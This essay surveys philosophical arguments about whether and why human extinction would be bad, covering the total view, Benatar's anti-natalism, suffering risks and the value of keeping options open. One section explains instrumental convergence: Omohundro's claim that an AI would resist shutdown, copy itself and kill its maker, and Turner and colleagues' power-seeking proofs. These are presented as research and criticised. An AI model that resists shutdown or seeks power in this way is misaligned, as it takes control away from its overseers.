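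Frick's argument has different practical consequences from the total view. A language with a billion speakers is not a thousand times more alive than one with a million. If humanity is valuable in Frick's way, we have reason to keep it going but no obvious reason to multiply it by settling other planets. The argument therefore favours making humanity safer over making it larger, without assuming an upper limit on the value of wellbeing.

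G. A. Cohen thought we should conserve valuable things that already exist, even when we could replace them with something a little better. Someone who agrees might refuse to exchange an old church for a slightly finer new one. Mogensen mentions Cohen and Frick as philosophers whose arguments support treating humanity as something to conserve.

It then matters who comes after us. Mogensen notes that people who want to conserve humanity will naturally define it by likeness to people today, so descendants with radically alien minds and bodies would not count, however happy they were. On the total view, their happiness would be as good as ours. Others might care about the values that govern the future and accept any descendants, as long as the changes that led to them happened for good reasons. Finneron-Burns argues in *‘Humanity’* that what we take humanity to mean depends on what we value about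 humans. People who agree that humanity should survive can therefore want very different futures. Torres observes that two people may both want to prevent human extinction even though one is trying to create a posthuman species to replace us and the other would find that repugnant.

Scheffler also gives an argument that does not depend on anyone's despair. He sees something close to a conceptual connection between valuing a thing and wanting it to last. Much of what we value, such as friendship, music and jokes, consists of things people do, so it would end with us. A critic may object that this shows only what people want, and that once there are no people, no wants remain to be frustrated. But we don't usually think that death cancels a person's wishes. For example, an executor who ignores a will seems to wrong the person who made it, even though that person can no longer mind.

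Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard also think that letting humanity end would wrong earlier generations, who made grave sacrifices for later ones, because those sacrifices are worthwhile only if later people exist and have lives worth living. Günther Anders, a philosopher who wrote about the atomic bomb, thought that extinction would be a second death for everyone who had ever lived, since nobody would be left to remember them. Some writers point to unfinished projects, such as a complete scientific theory of the universe, but these give us a reason to survive only until we finish them or find out that we can't.

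Hans Jonas argued that we have a duty to ensure that humanity continues. As far as we know, he argued, humans are the only creatures who can take moral responsibility for what they do, so morality has a place in the physical world only because of us. He proposed a new moral imperative that forbids acts that would destroy the possibility of future life with this capacity. Because this is a prohibition, it applies whether the future would hold a million people or ten quadrillion.

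It is less clear what would be wrong with a universe without moral agents. Nobody in it would break a promise, neglect a child, or violate any other rule of the form "if people exist, treat them well". Jonas therefore has to show that we must protect the existence of responsible beings as well as obey such rules. A related argument, which Torres takes from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, is that our extinction would remove the only moral agents who will ever arise in the universe. That would make us much more important than we would be based on our numbers alone, but the argument fails if there are ever others.

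Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, holds that the only value in humanity's future is the total welfare of future lives. He concedes that theories on which humanity has value beyond the welfare of the people in it are more attractive at first sight, but he thinks they face a problem when the two kinds of value conflict.

Suppose that if humanity survives, every future life will be miserable and nothing can ever improve. Extinction is then clearly better, and Frick and Scheffler can agree, since both want humanity to flourish rather than merely survive. Fanciullo expects them to say the same if every life would be just barely not worth living. He assumes that everyone prefers survival if every life would be just barely worth living. He then imagines changing the lives from slightly bad to slightly good, one at a time. At some point survival becomes better than extinction,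 and anyone who thinks humanity has additional value must say where that point is.

Suppose a slightly good life is worth 1, a slightly bad life −1, and the existence of humanity an extra million. A future with 999,998 more bad lives than good ones is then better than extinction, even though people's lives in it, taken together, contain more bad than good. Fanciullo finds it implausible that humanity's value could make up for this. The extra million could count only when good lives outnumber bad ones, but then changing a single life from slightly bad to slightly good could improve the future by more than a million, which seems arbitrary.

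Frick has some room to reply, since he suggests that our reason to ensure survival would be "outweighed or cancelled" if our descendants' lives were not worth living. If it is only outweighed, he accepts that humanity's survival can be worth some misery, and perhaps accepting a small amount is not absurd. If it is cancelled, the value of survival might fade gradually as people flourish less, which would avoid the sudden jump. But some futures with more misery than happiness would still be better than extinction, unless that value reached zero exactly when total welfare did.

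Fanciullo's objection also limits how strong this reason for survival can be. If the extra value is modest, it can outweigh the bad in a future only if that future is slightly bad overall, but it also gives only a modest reason to prevent extinction. To match the loss on the total view, the extra value would have to be about 10^16, and it could then outweigh a future in which almost all of the ten quadrillion lives were slightly bad. People who defend humanity's value in itself do not claim anything so extreme.

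Toby Handfield argues that the main reasons for prolonging our species are partial ones, which will come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. There may be impartial reasons too, but he is fairly confident that these will eventually favour ending the species sooner. If so, our descendants may face a tragic conflict between an impartial duty to end the species and duties to continue it for the people and projects they care about.

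### Why survival might be bad

Some philosophers think the impartial reasons already point that way, or might. Parfit came to wonder whether the future would be good enough to outweigh its suffering. Mogensen describes Parfit's discussion of this question, in the last book published in his lifetime, as brief and inconclusive. Parfit leaned towards thinking it would be, but wrote only that our descendants might make the future very good.

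This doubt matters a great deal on the total view. Extinction is terrible on that view because it would prevent so many good lives, but if those lives would be even slightly bad on average, their number makes survival terrible instead. Suppose a good life is worth 1 and the average future life is worth −0.00001, which is almost neutral. Ten quadrillion such lives add up to −10^11, more than twelve times the loss from eight billion deaths.

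These calculations count only humans. Mogensen points out that the great majority of beings with moral status have always been animals, and that their lives must also count when we ask what human survival is worth. Todd May thinks we should take seriously the idea that human extinction would be desirable, because people torment so many animals and will probably go on doing so. But an engineered pandemic that killed all humans would probably not wipe out distantly related species, so we would also need to know how animals would fare without us.

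David Benatar defends anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to have children, by comparing a person's existence with their never existing. His case for extinction therefore does not depend on predictions about how lives will go. If the person exists, their pain is bad and their pleasure is good. If they never exist, the absence of pain is good even though nobody enjoys it, while the absence of pleasure is not bad, because nobody misses it. So never existing is better in terms of pain and no worse in terms of pleasure. Benatar concludes that coming into existence is always a harm, even for someone whose long and happy life contains a single toothache, and that it would be better if there were no more people.

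Critics can raise the same objection here as with the procreation asymmetry, that nobody is spared the pain if nobody ever exists. People who accept the asymmetry can still reject Benatar's view if they think happiness can make up for pain within a life. Mogensen has argued in a separate paper that the asymmetry does not support anti-natalism.

Benatar distinguishes "killing-extinction" from "dying-extinction" and accepts only the second, in which people stop having children and die when they would have died anyway. This is consistent, since someone can regret that a life began and still think it wrong to end it. He also worries about how miserable the last generation would be, and allows that creating some new people might be justified so that humanity could die out in stages. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which wants humans to disappear for the sake of the natural world, also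 rejects any method that would cause suffering or cut lives short. Torres found few exceptions among pro-extinctionists, but one of them, the Gaia Liberation Front, has called for the murder of everyone.

Other doubts come from downside-focused views, which in practice give priority to preventing bad lives or suffering over creating good lives. Greaves and Tarsney assume that extinction would be very bad, but cite David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, along with Benatar and others, for the contrary view. People who hold downside-focused views usually worry less about the ordinary hardship of life on Earth than about the chance that a civilisation spread across many planets would contain far more suffering than has ever existed. This might happen if cruel or careless people controlled such a civilisation, or if it created vast numbers of digital minds and treated them as tools. Such dangers are known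 as suffering risks, or s-risks.

An invented example shows how this can turn a person against survival. Suppose that if humanity survives, it has a 99 per cent chance of producing 10^16 happy lives and a 1 per cent chance of producing 10^15 miserable ones. The expected number of miserable lives is 10^13, about a thousandth of the expected number of happy ones. Someone who gives a miserable life the same weight as a happy one therefore has strong reason to want humanity to survive, but someone who gives it more than about a thousand times as much weight does not. Saving eight billion people from an early death is too small a benefit to make much difference to either conclusion.

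That calculation assumes that extinction would prevent the suffering. If AI killed everyone and then spread through space, it might create minds that suffer. A war or pandemic might leave survivors, who could rebuild a crueller or less stable civilisation and settle space later. Someone who caused a catastrophe to reduce suffering could easily increase it.

Similar points came up in the comments on *Arguments for Why Preventing Human Extinction is Wrong*, an EA Forum post that lists six reasons why survival might be bad. One commenter noted that conflict, polarisation and unsafe AI development raise the risks of both extinction and vast suffering, so people who fear either outcome have reason to reduce all three. Others pointed out that most people with suffering-focused views do not endorse causing extinction. One of them argued that an impartial concern for suffering supports strong rules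 of thumb in favour of cooperation and non-violence. Two more shared Pascal Costa's thought that only humans could put things right. One, a self-described "fairly devoted anti-natalist", was thinking of suffering animals, and the other hoped that our descendants might one day relieve suffering elsewhere in the universe.

Most of these reasons depend on circumstances and would be weak if a painless method were certain to work and no other beings could suffer afterwards. One participant in the discussion declined to press a hypothetical button that would painlessly end all life forever, but "only because of epistemic humility", and might have pressed it in a universe shared with just a few like-minded people. Someone who wants a reason less dependent on circumstances needs a second principle alongside the reduction of suffering, as Popper had. This could be Ross's duty not to harm, or a duty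 to respect other people's plans, most of which depend on humanity's survival.

Refusing to cause extinction is also a much weaker commitment than working to prevent it. A person with a downside-focused view can oppose every plan to harm humanity, wish well to those who guard against pandemics, and still spend all their own money on making the worst futures less likely. This person agrees with people who hold the total view that no one should cause extinction, but does not share their priority of preventing it.

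In the table below, the total view appears twice because its verdict changes completely with the quality of future lives.

| View | What extinction destroys | Reason to prevent extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Total view, if future lives are good on average | About 10^16 good lives, plus the rest of eight billion lives in progress | Enormous, and almost entirely due to people not yet born |
| Total view, if future lives are bad on average | The rest of eight billion lives, but also a greater amount of misery | None overall if the future is long enough |
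| Person-affecting view | The lives, hopes and projects of people alive now | Strong, but about 1.25 million times weaker than on the optimistic total view |
| Finneron-Burns's contractualism | Whatever existing people could reasonably object to losing | Strong if people would suffer or die against their will; none if they freely choose to have no children |
| Frick's and Cohen's case for conserving humanity | Something valuable for its own sake | Substantial while people flourish, with no obvious reason to increase their number |
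| Scheffler's account of valuing | Activities and relationships we want to last, and the point of much that we do now | Substantial, even for people with no interest in maximising happiness |
| Jonas's imperative | The possibility of moral responsibility | A strict duty, however many people the future would hold |
| Benatar's anti-natalism | The rest of the lives already in progress | Strong against killing; none against dying out through childlessness |
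| Downside-focused views | The rest of the lives in progress, and future happiness at a reduced weight | Weak, absent or reversed, depending on the risk of vast suffering |

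## Survival as a means to almost any end

Anyone who cares about something that needs people has a reason to want humanity to survive, whether or not they think humanity is valuable in itself or that happy people make the world better. In *Existential risk as common cause* (2018), Gavin Leech, writing under the username technicalities, imagined a person who thinks that only art makes life worth living. This person might spend their days in galleries, earn money to support artists, or campaign for public funding of the arts. Leech thought there was also a case for paying attention to how the world might end, because nobody would be left to enjoy art if humanity died out.

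### One argument for many values

The argument's premises are that aesthetic experience is good for its own sake and that the extinction of life would permanently end it. It follows that reducing existential risk is good, if only because it protects the conditions for aesthetic experience.

The same reasoning applies to values other than art. A scientist who values knowledge for its own sake can point out that our libraries might outlast us, but nobody would understand them. Someone who values justice can point out that only people hold fair trials, share things fairly or make amends. Leech borrows Caspar Oesterheld's list of more than a hundred things a person might value for their own sake, including abundance, wisdom, idolatry, envy and crime, and the reasoning works for almost all of them.

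Whether extinction destroys a good may depend on how a person understands that good. Extinction ends justice if justice means people treating each other fairly, but not if it means only that nobody suffers injustice, because an empty world meets that condition. Peace, which is also on Oesterheld's list, has the same ambiguity.

The premises also cover only extinction, while the conclusion covers existential risk in general. A permanent dictatorship matters to the art lover only if it would be bad for art, and a dictator who promoted the arts might even be an improvement. The premises don't favour *Homo sapiens* in particular either, since the art lover would lose nothing if our successors painted and enjoyed paintings.

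### Dead ends and open paths

People who study AI had already applied the same idea to machines. Omohundro (2008) argues in *The Basic AI Drives* that, without special precautions, a chess-playing robot will resist shutdown, copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources with no regard for anyone's safety. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) explains why it would resist shutdown. An unplugged robot wins no games, so a robot whose only goal is to win at chess has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. If its maker keeps trying, it has a reason to murder the maker, since nothing in its goal counts against doing so.

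Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reports that his nine-year-old nephew has no trouble explaining to friends that survival is a means to almost any end. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version: "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Leech's remark about art is worded almost the same way.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the general idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. He holds that some things, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, make success more likely across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His argument about survival applies to any agent whose goal extends into the future. An agent that still exists later can often help achieve its goal then, so it has a reason to survive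 even if it places no value on its own existence.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalised part of this in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They represent the world as a set of states connected by possible moves, and a goal as a reward for each state. In a simplified version of their set-up, an agent can move into a shutdown state, which it can never leave, or into a corridor that leads to three rooms, in any of which it can stay forever. If the agent cares only about its average reward over a very long time, the corridor's reward hardly matters, and the best first move depends on which of the four final states has the highest reward.

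Suppose the rewards are 4, 3, 2 and 1. There are 24 ways to assign them to the four final states, each a different goal. Shutdown has the highest reward in six of these, and one of the three rooms has it in the other 18, so the corridor is the better choice under three-quarters of the goals. With 99 rooms, it would be the better choice under 99 per cent of them.

Turner and colleagues define "most" goals by taking any set of rewards and considering every way of assigning them to states. They prove that, under certain conditions, the choice that leaves more final states open is best in at least as many of these cases as the choice that leaves fewer. They define power as how well an agent could do on average across many goals. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state can expect 1/2, an agent that can choose between two final states can expect 2/3,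 and one that can choose among three can expect 3/4.

They also apply the result to the video game Pac-Man. When a ghost catches the player, the game enters a "game over" state and stays there, while a player who escapes can still reach thousands of other states. Most goals therefore favour escaping, although most have nothing to do with the game's normal score.

More options are not always better. In another of their examples, one path leads to three final states and a second leads to two of the same three. The first path gives the agent more power, but with random rewards the second is better two-thirds of the time. The theorem about final states avoids this problem by comparing choices that lead to separate sets of final states.

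Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power. Their proofs cover agents that always choose perfectly and can see the whole of a finite world. Trained systems rarely choose perfectly, and most real tasks involve hidden information. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli extend this work to agents that choose less well, including some that choose at random.

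Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, reaches a more limited conclusion. He also supposes that an agent's desires are random, and finds that it will tend to make choices that leave it more choices later. But he finds no tendency towards survival itself or towards gathering resources. A machine whose only goal is to bring you milk as soon as possible has no reason to develop advanced technology first, because that would delay the milk. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but thinks it may not predict much, since we cannot always tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing what it wants.

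### From machines to moral views

The idea of a dead end applies fairly well to morality. Humanity cannot recover from extinction, but as long as it survives, people can still fill the world with art, knowledge or justice, and they have time to learn which of these matter.

One objection to the argument about machines does not affect Leech's argument. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that something would help many agents achieve their goals from the claim that they would pursue it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Leech needs only the first kind of claim, that survival would help, and the assumption that we have some reason to protect whatever helps us achieve something worthwhile.

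Turner and colleagues' counting argument applies poorly to moral views. It gives every reassignment of rewards equal weight, but people don't get their moral views by reassigning values at random. Thorstad makes a similar objection about machines. He values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. We can swap those numbers on paper, but that doesn't mean he could easily have ended up valuing robbery. This partly helps Leech's argument, because most people care about things that only people can do. But it also means that support for survival has to come from the views people hold, or have good reason to hold, rather than from a count of possible views.

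A count also depends on how we divide up the things we count. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. If every state in Dreamland consists of something harmless, such as counting sheep, Dreamland is little different from shutdown. Yet if it is large enough, most reassignments of rewards favour entering it. Oesterheld's list has the same weakness, since competition and competitiveness appear as separate values, as do peace and peace of mind. Someone could also add entries in favour of extinction by listing a hundred kinds of suffering it would end.

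When the chess robot protects itself, it protects a chess player, but an art lover who helps humanity survive leaves the future to people who may not care about art. Bostrom points out that software able to copy itself may have little reason to preserve any particular body, as long as something with the same goals carries on. Similarly, human survival is useful to the art lover only to the extent that someone in the future cares about art and has enough power to make some.

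### From a reason to the strongest reason

Leech expected readers to find it unremarkable that the end of the world is bad from many points of view. He thought the argument would be interesting only if it showed that reducing existential risk was the most important way to serve all these values. He wrote that this would be true if extinction was fairly likely fairly soon and we could do something about it. He did not say exactly how likely extinction had to be, but he thought it implausible that one lifetime of promoting a good directly could outweigh all future instances of that good.

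An example with invented numbers shows when this is true. Call all the good that the world produces in a typical year "a year's worth", and suppose the amount never changes. Someone who wants as much art as possible could spend a career reducing the risk of extinction, perhaps as one of 10,000 equally useful people who together lower it by one percentage point. That person's share is one in a million. If humanity would otherwise last another 10,000 years, the career protects

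10,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.01 of a year's worth of art.

Alternatively, the art lover could fund artists and so add a ten-thousandth of a year's worth annually for 40 years. This produces

40 × 1/10,000 = 0.004 of a year's worth.

Preventing extinction is therefore two and a half times as good. The two careers are equally good if the future lasts 4,000 years, and funding artists is better if it is shorter. This break-even point is proportional to how much the direct work achieves, so it falls to 40 years for someone who could add only a millionth of a year's worth annually.

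The calculation assumes that the benefits of direct work end with the career. If direct work instead permanently raised the world's output of art by a ten-thousandth, it would be a hundred times better than the work on extinction, regardless of how long humanity lasted. A longer future therefore strengthens the case for preventing extinction only when the alternative is a project whose effects fade.

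Discounting future art weakens the case for reducing extinction risk, whereas a longer future strengthens it. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, even an endless future of art is worth only about as much as 100 years of undiscounted art, and funding artists is far better than reducing extinction risk.

But if the future is very long, even a small chance of success may be enough. Leech exempts people who are confident that nobody can affect the chance of extinction, but only if their confidence is well above 99 per cent. Suppose humanity could last ten million years, the figure Carl Sagan used. A one-in-a-million reduction in risk would then protect ten years' worth of art. Someone who is 99 per cent sure that work to reduce the risk is useless should still expect it to protect a tenth of a year's worth, which is 25 times what funding artists would produce. They would have to be more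 than 99.96 per cent sure to prefer funding artists.

But the expected length of the future depends on the risk of extinction. If that risk is a constant 1 in 4,000 per year, or roughly 2.5 per cent a century, humanity can expect to last about 4,000 years. At any higher constant risk, a one-in-a-million reduction would do less good than funding artists. This is awkward for anyone who argues for work to prevent extinction on the grounds that extinction is likely.

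Leech originally exempted people who were almost certain that extinction would not happen. He changed his mind because Toby Ord argued that these people should expect a very long future, so any reduction in the risk protects more. But a small risk may be harder to reduce by a given amount. Suppose a project removes 1 per cent of this year's risk. If the risk is 1 in 1,000 every year, the project lowers it by 1 in 100,000 and protects about 1,000 years, which is worth 0.01 years of art. If the risk is 1 in 10,000, the project lowers it by 1 in a million and protects about 10,000 years, which is also worth 0.01 years of art. The two effects cancel out, and even removing all of this year's risk would gain only one year's worth of art.

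Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward* challenges the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* makes the surprising point that a higher background level of risk weakens the case for reducing it. The case is stronger if the danger will pass. If the risk is 1 in 1,000 this year but 1 in 10,000 in every later year, removing 1 per cent of this year's risk is worth 0.1 of a year's value, ten times what it would be worth if the risk stayed at 1 in 1,000.

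All these figures assume that the work helps. If a project has a 60 per cent chance of lowering the risk by one in a million and a 40 per cent chance of raising it by as much, the expected reduction is a fifth of one in a million, and the break-even point rises to 20,000 years. Jeff Kaufman is sceptical that people can make progress without good feedback, and nobody can observe whether they have prevented an extinction. In the comments, Leech called this probably the decisive objection within effective altruism. It affected his own choice of work in AI safety, though he wondered whether Kaufman's attitude was a bad kind of risk aversion.

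The length of the future makes no difference to people who care only about those alive today. Leech was unsure whether to exempt them, but guessed that they would also have to act if the chance of extinction in the next 80 years was around 1 per cent. One commenter replied that, taking a model by Gregory Lewis at face value, saving a present life by reducing existential risk costs $100,000, against $3,500 through the Against Malaria Foundation. Another cited estimates of $3 to $1,000 per life for work on AI. These estimates differ so much that people who ignore future generations can't tell from the argument alone where to send their money. Leech conceded that the argument was not conclusive.

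### Honouring and promoting

The calculation is also irrelevant to people who don't think that valuing something means producing as much of it as possible. Leech uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's distinction between honouring a value, which means living up to it yourself, and promoting it, which means making it more common or more likely in future. Suppose a journalist could expose a network of fraudsters by telling one lie. A journalist who promotes honesty might tell it to reduce lying overall, but one who honours honesty would refuse.

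People who only honour honesty can do so perfectly until the world ends, without trying to prevent its end. Leech associates this attitude with Kantians, Aristotelians and some religions, and accepts that the argument may not apply to them unless preventing extinction is a duty or a virtue, or an instance of one, such as generosity. He therefore claims only that the argument works for consequentialists, whatever their goals. He first thought it would be stronger for people who are unsure what is good, but dropped this idea because people can also be unsure whether to maximise anything, or whether anything is good.

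The philosopher Pummer claims that every minimally plausible ethics of honouring includes some promotion. Leech doubted that such an ethics could include promotion without becoming a disguised form of rule utilitarianism, the view that we should follow whichever rules have the best results. Ross's list of duties suggests that it can, since the list includes both keeping promises and improving other people's lives, which is a kind of promotion. A follower of Ross has a reason to help prevent extinction, but has to weigh it against other duties, and a larger number of future people need not be decisive.

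Views about nature can divide in the same way. One commenter on *Existential risk as common cause* argued that people who value other species should want humans to survive. The sun is growing brighter, and in 500 million to 1 billion years the heat will generally drive animals and plants extinct unless someone shades the Earth or moves them to other planets. Leech replied that deep ecologists, who value nature for its own sake, probably want it to take its course without us, not to have as much of it as possible. The commenter agreed that some do, but thought others valued working ecosystems or the number of species, which humans could help preserve.

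Religious believers may also think that the task belongs to God. The commenter dominicroser suggested that it may be for God, not us, to decide how many people there should be. He noted that the command in Genesis is to fill the earth, which humanity has arguably done. Leech answered that God might act through ordinary causes, including human effort, in which case believers who give weight to consequences would still have to work on the problem. dominicroser thought that God also acts in addition to human agency, and that Christians therefore have reason to be somewhat less concerned than atheists. *Existential risk from a Thomist Christian perspective*, by contrast, emphasises that humanity's survival depends partly on us.

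Leech did not know how common it is to honour values without promoting them. The one study he mentioned surveyed about a thousand people in Sweden, which he suspected was unusually consequentialist.

### Who else is exempt

Leech lists several other groups who can reject the argument. The table shows where each of them parts company with the art lover.

| Exempt group | Point of disagreement |
|---|---|
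| Nihilists | Nothing is good for its own sake |
| Egoists | Only the person's own good matters |
| People who put those close to them first | No number of distant people outweighs family and neighbours |
| People who reject expected value in ethics | Moral decisions should not depend on estimates of probability |
| Satisficers | Once there is enough of the good, more has no moral significance |
| Absolute negative utilitarians and anti-natalists | The lives that extinction prevents are not good overall |
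| People who fear vast suffering more than extinction | The end of the world is not the worst outcome |

Some of these exemptions are doubtful. Leech acknowledges that even egoists have something to lose if, as Samuel Scheffler argues, our own lives depend on humanity having a future. Satisficers are exempt only if they count the good over the whole of history. Someone who wants every generation to have enough music can be content with the amount people have today and still want it to continue. People who put their families first would lose them in an extinction, though they may reasonably trust others to deal with the threat. One commenter suspected that this trust, combined with a preference for local problems, was among the most common reasons people outside effective altruism would resist the argument.

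### Extinction also ends what is bad

A commenter on Leech's post pointed out that the same reasoning works in reverse. Suffering is bad for its own sake, and extinction would permanently end all suffering, so extinction is good in at least one respect. The same argument applies to cruelty, racism or injustice, just as the original argument applies to knowledge or justice as well as art. Some entries on Oesterheld's list, such as pain, look more like bads than goods.

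Leech asked how many people primarily value removing something bad, given that almost everyone values at least one of the goods. Another commenter, MichaelStJules, answered that even more people object to at least one of the bads, and that people agree more about suffering, cruelty and injustice than about what is good. He thought the issue was therefore how to weigh the goods against the bads. Since most people are not anti-natalists, he expected them to think the good outweighs the bad, unless they hadn't thought about it enough. Leech agreed.

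This concession considerably weakens the argument, which had impressed Leech because it seemed to work for any value. Almost everyone who cares about art also cares about cruelty. Suppose the art lover thinks that the cruelty in a typical year is nine-tenths as bad as the art is good. Each year of survival is then worth a tenth as much as before, and the break-even point with funding artists rises from 4,000 years to 40,000. If the cruelty is even slightly worse than the art is good, preventing extinction does more harm than good on this person's values, and the harm grows with the length of the future. To conclude that they should prevent extinction because it would end something they value, people also need a view about the balance of good and bad in the future.

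### A suspicious agreement

Leech warned that convergence is often suspicious when people are trying to persuade themselves or others, and gave his own argument as an example. Gregory Lewis popularized this warning in effective altruism as "suspicious convergence". It would be surprising if the best option by one standard were also the best by a quite different one, so when someone claims that it is, we should suspect that they chose the conclusion first.

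Suppose five people with unrelated values each rank the same 20 projects. If their rankings are independent, the chance that all five put the same project first is 1 in 160,000. If they agree, either their values have something in common or someone has steered the reasoning.

Part of this agreement is not suspicious, because art, knowledge and justice all need people and extinction threatens all of them. This gives people with different values a reason to prevent extinction, but it doesn't show that they should all put it first. That depends on how much each could achieve directly, how long the results would last, and how much bad they expect along with the good, all of which differ from one value to another. For example, a composer whose work people will play for centuries and a philanthropist who pays for one season of concerts both care about music, but they should not expect to reach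 the same answer.

Leech intuitively estimated a 70 per cent chance that all the argument's premises and exemptions were correct. He already worked in AI safety, so the argument recommended something close to what he was doing. That doesn't make it wrong, but it is a reason to give extra weight to the judgement of art lovers who check the figures and have no stake in the answer.

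## Irreversibility and the value of keeping options open

An art lover might want humanity to survive for the sake of art. People who are unsure what is good may have a different reason to prevent extinction. If humanity survives, later people can learn more about what is good and act on it, but extinction would permanently end that possibility.

niplav made this point in Tremlett's thread, straight after the claim about downsides and upsides. niplav called threats of extinction "absorptive" and thought that lowering the chance of such an outcome lets our descendants do whatever they work out is best. In probability theory, an absorbing state is one that a process can enter but never leave, like the shutdown state in Turner and colleagues' model. Tremlett had a related worry. Visions of the future that he would have found unobjectionable a century ago would probably seem bad to him today,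 so he felt uncomfortable shaping the future beyond making sure there is one.

After human extinction, nobody could decide to bring humanity back in the light of new information, though intelligent life might evolve on Earth again. *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long-Term Future* (Rozendal, 2019), excerpted as *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, notes that the planet should stay habitable for complex life for a few hundred million to a billion years, long enough for another civilisation to evolve.

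### Waiting and learning

Economists worked out what it is worth to delay an irreversible choice in 1974. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area now or leave it wild for the time being. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that a dam would be worth 10. The wild valley is worth either 2 or 16, with equal probability, and botanists will know which in a few years. Its average value is 9, so the government might build the dam at once. If it waits, however, it can build the dam if the valley is worth 2 and keep the valley if it is worth 16. Waiting is therefore worth

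(10 + 16) / 2 = 13,

minus whatever the delay costs.

Arrow and Fisher called the extra 3 "quasi-option value". It exists even if the government doesn't mind taking risks. Claude Henry showed in the same year that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages choose irreversible projects too often.

Waiting doesn't always help. If the valley is worth either 2 or 8, the government will build the dam whatever the botanists find, so their research makes no difference. Waiting also doesn't help if a developer is about to take control of the valley and will build the dam anyway.

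The calculation for human survival is similar. Suppose survival leads with equal chance to a good future worth +10 or a bad one worth −8, and extinction counts as 0. If later people can't change course, survival is worth

½ × 10 + ½ × (−8) = 1.

If they would always recognise a bad future and end it before it did any harm, survival is worth

½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5.

The difference of 4 is the option value. Will MacAskill made this argument in 2014, pointing out that if we continue to exist, we can always let ourselves die out later or, more realistically, greatly reduce our population.

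This calculation does not give harms more weight than benefits. It also provides no extra reason to avoid extinction for people who are certain that the future will be good. They still think extinction would destroy something valuable, but they have no use for the option of ending that future.

### Time to work out what is good

Bostrom applied the idea to uncertainty about morality. We may not yet be able to imagine the best things humanity could achieve, so he thinks there is great value in preserving, and ideally improving, our ability to recognise value and steer towards it. He imagines a reliable genie who will grant humanity any wish for its future. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, we might choose a future that looked wonderful at the time but was badly flawed.

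Bostrom argues that humanity should aim for a state in which it has much better judgement, more technology and a greater ability to coordinate, without having corrupted its values along the way. He compares standing still to a rocket hovering in mid-air. Hovering burns fuel more slowly, but the rocket will crash when the fuel runs out, so it does better to burn fuel faster and escape Earth's gravity.

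In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord calls this waiting period the "long reflection". He proposes that humanity first make itself safe from existential catastrophe, then work out what kind of future would be best before doing anything it cannot undo. *Beyond Maxipok* also argues for a period of reflection. Its title refers to maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb that we should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. The post argues that if the future turns out to be great, a good process of reflection will almost certainly have helped steer us there, so we should already be putting the world in a position to begin one. It advises against committing to any particular version because we don't yet know what such a process requires.

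Reflection may not lead people to the choices we would want. One commenter on *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* thought that even thoughtful, human-controlled futures could be terrible, because people might risk vast suffering for great benefits or insist on harsh punishment. The commenter imagined AIs that want to fill the universe with paperclips and pause to reflect on whether the paperclips should be green or blue, which would not reassure us. On this view, keeping options open is most valuable to someone who will make the later choice themselves, and much less valuable when humanity as a whole will make it.

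### Who would use the option

The first calculation made survival worthwhile even if nobody ever used the option. Suppose instead that the bad future is worth −12, and let q be the probability that the people in it would end it. Survival is then worth

½ × 10 − ½ × 12 × (1 − q) = 5 − 6(1 − q).

This is positive only if q is more than one sixth. As the bad future gets worse, the required probability rises. If the bad future is worth −100, q must be more than 90 per cent.

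The main objection is that q is likely to be lowest in the worst futures. The post argues that people living in a dystopia are unlikely to be able or willing to reflect carefully and agree to stop existing, since a world whose people could do that probably wouldn't be so dystopian. Rozendal argues that later people would need both the ability to change humanity's course and the motivation to do so when things look bad. But people with both would probably have already made the future good, so the option exists mainly in good futures, where it isn't needed.

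The formula above hides this problem, because it uses a single average for all bad futures. Suppose half the bad futures are mild, worth −2, and half are dreadful, worth −22. The average is still −12. If people always end the mild ones and never end the dreadful ones, q is one half, and the formula says that survival is worth +2. The true figure is

½ × 10 + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × (−22) = −0.5.

The option is worth only 0.5 here, compared with 3 if people were equally likely to end either kind.

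Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, accept the objection even though they favour preventing extinction. They focus on whether later people could decide not to settle space, because they expect almost all future beings to live there. To make a better decision than we could, later people would need to have better values, understand the consequences better, or be more willing and able to act on what is right. To hold back from settling space, they would have to do well enough in all three respects, despite strong economic incentives, and stop every group from setting off on its own. If they had an independent one in two chance of doing well enough in each respect, q would be one eighth, and survival in the example with −12 would be worth −0.25.

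Their own illustration uses invented numbers for the value of settling space. It assumes that careful reflection is equally likely to lead us to a downside-focused view, which they call "disvalue-focused", or to a balanced view. It also assumes that the people in control are equally likely to be indifferent to what we value or to share the values we would reach.

| View we would reach | Indifferent people in control | Good people in control |
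|---|---|---|
| Disvalue-focused | −100 | −10, or 0 if they decide not to settle |
| Balanced | −5 | 100 |

The average is −3.75 without the option and −1.25 with it. The option prevents the loss of 10 but not the loss of 100, because indifferent people would not use it. In a separate model, Brauner and Grosse-Holz assumed a 90 per cent chance that the value of the future lies between −0.9 and 0.9, and estimated that the option was worth 0.07. If the possible values follow a bell curve centred on zero, a perfectly reliable option would be worth about 0.22, so their estimate is roughly a third of the maximum.

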